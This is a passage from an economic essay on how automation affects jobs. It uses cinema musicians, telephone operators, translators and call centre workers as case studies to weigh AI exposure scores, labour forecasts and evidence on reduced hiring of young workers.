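Hollywood's studio players kept their advantage much longer. Los Angeles musicians still had plenty of recording work in the late 1990s, and the later decline was partly due to cheaper studios abroad. Better sound equipment improved the sound of their playing but couldn't play a new score. Better projection equipment did more of the projectionist's work, and better translation software does more of the translator's. Augmentation seems to last until the machine can do the tasks that the worker still does. Music generators can now produce a new score, so we can't predict from the studio players' long success how their successors will fare.

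The partly urban counties can't help settle the question, because Mauri estimated radio's effect only up to 1930. Musicians who gained there may have lost their advantage a few years later, when more people were used to hearing professional playing at home.

### Telephone operators

Most of the evidence on musicians and translators describes groups, so it can't show what happened to the individuals in them. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) provides that evidence for American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging in cables until dial telephones let callers connect themselves. In 1920, telephone operator was the most common job for white, American-born women under 20.

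The telephone company AT&T introduced dialling city by city, and smaller cities usually switched all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that dialling cut the work available to operators by about two-thirds.

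Young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them. Secretarial and restaurant work grew enough to replace the lost jobs, and newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20 percent after a switch. Women in their early twenties often went into office work that paid about as much, while teenagers more often became waitresses and earned less. Telephone charges typically went up after a switch, so cheaper calls did not create these jobs. Employment among young women did fall in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

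Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them between two censuses ten years apart, using family trees posted on the genealogy website FamilySearch because many women had changed their surnames when they married. Operators over 25 in cities that switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later than their peers elsewhere. Those who still had jobs had moved on average into occupations with 5 percent lower typical pay, while the typical pay of their peers' occupations had risen by 8 percent. These pay figures are for whole occupations, so they don't include any change in what a woman earned within hers.

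Displaced cinema musicians fared about as well as operators in the short run. In a government survey, 51 of 78 displaced operators had work a year later. So did 51 of the 73 musicians the Bureau of Labor Statistics could trace in Washington, although 19 of them had only part-time musical work. The musicians were also looking for work during the Depression. The operators' experience suggests that this was when other jobs were least likely to make up for the loss.

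Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimate that 28,000 translator jobs never appeared. Newcomers would have filled most of them, and if those newcomers are like the young women of the 1930s, many found other work. Translators with ten or twenty years in the profession are more like the operators over 25, because they have the most invested in a skill that is losing its value. Marketplace records can't show what happened to them, because the records stop when a translator leaves the site.

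## What the two cases imply for forecasts

In October 2017, a year after Google switched to neural translation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that American jobs for interpreters and translators would grow by 18 percent, from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. It expected 7 percent growth for all occupations, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. The Bureau's latest count, for 2025, is 73,900. Steady growth towards 80,300 would have brought the number to about 79,100 by then, so the occupation gained about half as many jobs as forecast.

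Software may not explain the whole shortfall. The Bureau changed its methods after 2018, so its counts for 2016 and 2025 aren't fully comparable, and forecasters in 2017 could not have anticipated the pandemic.

### The Bureau's later forecasts

In April 2025 the Bureau cut its ten-year forecast from 3 percent to 2 percent, as Slator reported, and it has forecast 2 percent twice more since then. The figures for 2024 to 2034 come from *Colorado Employment Trends*, a page on O*NET OnLine, a careers site sponsored by the US government.

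| Period | Jobs at the start | Jobs forecast at the end | Forecast growth | Forecast openings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–26 | 68,200 | 80,300 | 18 percent | |
| 2023–33 | 78,300 | 80,100 | 2 percent | 7,500 |
| 2024–34 | 75,300 | 76,600 | 2 percent | 6,900 |
| 2025–35 | 73,900 | 75,400 | 2 percent | 6,000 |

The Bureau's projected growth rate stayed the same, but the number of jobs it starts from fell by 4,400 in two years. It now expects fewer jobs in 2035 than it counted in 2023.

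These figures also suggest that it was mainly the self-employed who lost work. They made up 22 percent of the occupation in 2016, 32 percent in 2023 and 28 percent in 2025. That works out at about 53,200 employees in all three years, while the number of self-employed rose from about 15,000 to 25,100 and then fell to 20,700. The self-employed are harder to count, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop is consistent with the losses researchers found on freelance marketplaces.

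The Bureau of Labor Statistics argues that many translation jobs "cannot be entirely automated" because computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. But the occupation could still shrink if AI makes translators faster and clients don't buy enough extra translation to keep them all busy.

### What an exposure score measures

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne tried another kind of forecast in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They estimated the probability that computers could take over each occupation and concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk. Ryan Stevens, in *Payrolls to Prompts*, credits them with pioneering the research in which economists now score occupations by their exposure to AI.

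"The Future of Employment", by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, gave interpreters and translators a 38 percent probability of computerisation. One occupation's outcome can't prove that number right or wrong. Jobs can also be lost without computers taking over an occupation. Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes later estimated that machine translation had kept about 28,000 translator jobs from being created by 2023, although computers had not taken over translation as an occupation.

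Most newer scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the typical tasks of each occupation. People or an AI model judge whether AI could help with each task, and researchers average the answers. In the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, a task gets 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the chatbot would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise. A job with ten equally important tasks, of which five get 1, two get 0.5 and three get 0, scores 0.6.

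Other researchers look at what people ask chatbots to do. The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what share of requests to the model Claude relate to each task. *Working with AI*, the Microsoft study that ranked interpreters and translators first, used conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot.

These exposure scores can't predict whether demand for workers will rise or fall. Under Bessen's formula, a tool cuts hours if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and raises them if it is above 1, but its exposure score is the same either way. In 1927, cinema musicians and Hollywood studio players both played music for films for a living, so a score based on their tasks would have been similar for both groups.

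Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that exposure scores measure whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely and how fast it is. Some researchers try to correct for this, including Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) at Statistics Canada, who used an index adjusted for complementarity to assess Canada's cultural industries, including musical groups and artists. Such adjustments usually lower the estimated risk for jobs that involve responsibility for serious mistakes. Legal translation should therefore look safer than other translation, but it was among the weakest fields in the 2025 ELIS survey.

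According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Manning and Aguirre fill another gap by asking which groups could adapt if they lost their jobs. Workers in two occupations with the same score can differ greatly in their ability to adapt, as older telephone operators differed from the young women who would have followed them.

### How long losses take

| Workers | Usable machine | When losses appeared | Size |
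|---|---|---|---|
| American cinema musicians | 1926–27 | 1928–31 | Half of union theatre jobs in two years |
| American interpreters and translators | 2006 | After about 2010 or 2018, depending on the count | Share of employment almost 20 percent below its peak |
| Translators on one freelance marketplace | November 2022 | January 2023 | 7 percent of jobs, then 12 percent by October |
| Call centre workers worldwide | November 2022 | 2024 | 5 percent by 2026 |

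The call centre figures come from Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The dates for translators depend on the source. The Financial Times reported that growth nearly stopped around 2010, four years after Google released its statistical system. The Bureau's job totals kept growing quickly until 2018, a lag of twelve years.

Part of the difference between these groups comes from the quality threshold, the point at which buyers accept a machine's output without a person's involvement. Cinema owners everywhere had much the same threshold, because a soundtrack that satisfied audiences in New York satisfied them in St Louis too. Translation buyers' thresholds vary. A tourist reading a menu could put up with Google Translate in 2006, but a hospital still needs someone to check its consent forms. Improvements in translation software therefore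 removed work gradually.

A large saving doesn't speed up the replacement of workers if the machine can't do the work well enough. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10, while one handled by an AI agent would cost pennies. Yet some companies that dismissed their call centre staff soon hired people again, because the technology wasn't good enough and customers strongly preferred talking to a person.

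Once the machine is good enough, contract length affects when jobs are lost. Most of Washington's cinema musicians lost their jobs in October 1930, when the union signed a new agreement. Broadway's 2003 settlement fixed minimum orchestra sizes for ten years. A client on a freelance marketplace has no commitment beyond the current job.

Spending on freelancers took longer to fall than job postings did. Stevens used payment records from Ramp, the expense management company where he works, to follow firms that had hired through freelance marketplaces in early 2022. Marketplaces received 0.66 percent of the firms' spending in late 2021 and 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The firms' total spending on marketplaces began to fall only in the third quarter of 2024, so the share dropped at first mainly because they were spending more on other things.

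More than half of the firms that paid for marketplace freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later. Stevens chose firms that were hiring in 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway, because many firms hire a freelancer for one project and never need another. He doesn't report how many firms normally stop within three years.

When a few large buyers account for much of the demand for a kind of work, job losses can come later and more suddenly. According to the LessWrong post, some American companies, such as AT&T and Wells Fargo, employ more than 30,000 call centre workers each. A company of that size may test AI agents for years with little change in headcount, then replace thousands of people after one decision. Forecasters who extend the recent trend would miss this. Schools, hospitals and small firms make thousands of separate decisions about translation,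 so that work should decline more smoothly.

Companies are adopting AI much faster than they are cutting jobs. In May 2026, two-thirds of firms in a Texas survey used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier (Smith 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*). But a firm counts as an AI user whether its staff use a chatbot to draft emails or a chatbot answers all its customers.

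### What a useful forecast would include

The Bureau forecasts jobs and openings but not pay. In 2016 the median interpreter or translator with an employer earned $46,120, 25 percent more than the median for all workers. By 2025 the difference was 18 percent. Translators' median pay rose by 30 percent over those nine years, while consumer prices rose by about 34 percent. Even if the forecast of 18 percent job growth had been exactly right, a student who chose the occupation in 2017 because of it would have had no warning that pay would fall behind prices and other workers' pay, or of how much of the work would consist of correcting machine drafts.

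A forecast should therefore cover pay and job content as well as headcount, and it should state its counterfactual. "Translator jobs will grow by 2 percent" and "software will displace a quarter of translators" can both be true if jobs would otherwise have grown quickly. The choice of counterfactual can also create an apparent loss. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. If white-collar hiring was unusually fast before 2020, some of those jobs would not have existed even without AI.

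An occupation's early gains from AI are weak evidence of how it will fare later, as transcreators found after 2022 and web developers seem to have found by 2026. A forecaster who sees AI helping an occupation today should also ask what customers would need before they could do without its workers. Gains can also go to people outside the occupation. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Cheaper translation created new demand there, but the sellers benefited and the machine did the translating.

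Forecasts should treat current workers and new entrants separately. The Bureau expects about 60,000 openings for interpreters and translators over the next ten years, of which only 1,500 would be new jobs. Nearly all the rest depend on employers replacing people who leave. If employers left one in ten of those posts empty, employment would fall by about 6 percent instead of growing by 2 percent, without any layoffs.

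Whether incumbents or entrants lose more depends on how employers cut jobs. Dial telephones eliminated most of a city's operator jobs at once, which hurt incumbents more than entrants. If employers stop hiring instead, incumbents keep their jobs and entrants lose out.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best 2026 evidence on other cognitive work fits the second pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' scores and divided them into five groups.

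Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

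The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, as with the translator jobs that were never created. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. This distinction predicts job losses better than exposure to AI alone. It resembles the best explanation of what happened to translators and musicians, which is whether the customer still needs a person.

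Employees' base pay has not adjusted, unlike freelance translators' rates. Employers seldom cut the salaries of current staff, so studies of employees' pay alone could miss AI's effect for years.

Older workers' jobs may not stay safe from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew for experienced people in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which is gained through practice. But on freelance marketplaces, experienced translators lost more work than beginners, as clients came to care less about a translator's record. Employees may have more protection than freelancers because their employers know their work and can give them other tasks.

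Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for the education that occupations require, and young workers' employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. However, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes high rates a less likely cause.

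Studies from France and Canada also point to hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts have ended as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people who already had such jobs were about as likely to keep them as people in other occupations. But it also found that the risk of unemployment began rising in 2019, so ChatGPT can't explain all of the increase.

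### Call centres

Call centres are a useful comparison with translation because the work also consists mostly of language, but companies usually buy it in large contracts. Revelio Labs has quarterly counts of call centre workers worldwide since 2009. Until 2024 the number never fell from one year to the next. It has now fallen for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest, and is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak.

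The company, which sells workforce data, also offers a rough comparison group. Call centre employment in middle-income countries grew in step with other white-collar work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or shrank while the other work kept growing. This comparison is better evidence of AI's effect than the fall alone, though a move towards self-service websites could have had the same effect.

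The decline began in rich countries, which could also mean that companies were moving the work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. In that case, AI could add jobs in the Philippines while removing them in Ohio. The worldwide total is falling, so moving work abroad doesn't explain all of the loss.

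Of the call centre workers in middle-income countries who changed occupation, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), software or data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, like the Washington cinema musicians who found other work but earned less.

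American payroll data differ from the worldwide trend in one respect. Employment of older customer service representatives has been stable or growing since ChatGPT's release, while employment of the youngest has fallen, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

### Studies that find little effect

Several studies have found little or no effect on employment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite Danish research that found effects of less than 1 percent. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI, although the number of coders under 30 stagnated. Its November 2026 study found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for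 decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that month, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

This finding challenges the claim that AI has already changed employment broadly. If hiring is weak everywhere, a slow economy is a simpler explanation than AI. But the finding doesn't contradict the American gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, because a slump that affects both equally wouldn't create that gap.

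Translators' history also shows that a few years without visible job losses are weak evidence that none will come. In 2009, three years after Google released its statistical system, a study of American translators' jobs would have found healthy growth. Frey estimates that by 2023 the software had left the occupation about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been. But anyone whose prediction of job losses fails can use the same argument to say that the losses are still to come. Forecasters can avoid this by naming a test in advance. For example, if AI is causing the gap among young workers, the gap should not close while the models keep improving and more firms use them.

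### How far the two cases apply to other work

Translation is closer to what language models do than almost any other job. The input and output are both text, and companies can train models on huge collections of documents paired with their translations. Much of what a nurse or a site manager does never becomes text, so a forecast that applied translators' losses to every occupation exposed to AI would probably overstate the effect.

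This objection is weaker for work that models have since learned to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of problems on a software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. Programming once looked much further than translation from what language models do. Translators may therefore have been affected early rather than being an exception, at least among people whose finished work is text or code.

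Freelancers are also unusually exposed. Most of the large losses among translators appear in records from freelance marketplaces, while the number of American translators with employers seems to have been the same in 2025 as in 2016. Most cognitive workers in rich countries are employees, so the payroll studies are a better guide for them than marketplace data. Those studies suggest that employers will usually reduce hiring before they cut pay or dismiss workers.

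Music differs from most work because one recording can serve millions of listeners. A tax return prepared for one bakery is no use to the bakery next door, so recording could never have replaced accountants as it replaced cinema musicians. Generative AI weakens this protection because it can prepare a new return for each bakery. The gains would then go to the software's owner, and no accountants would benefit as the Hollywood musicians who recorded the soundtracks did.

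Translators and musicians are also a biased sample, because people cite them precisely for the reason that machines imitate what they sell. Software that takes over a side task attracts less attention, even when the workers benefit. For example, accounting clerks' pay rose after computers took over their basic bookkeeping, although the number of clerks fell. Translators' history is therefore most useful for jobs whose customers could use the machine's output directly, such as writing routine reports or answering common customer questions. It is a poor guide to jobs in which the machine's output only informs someone's decision, as a scan informs a surgeon's.
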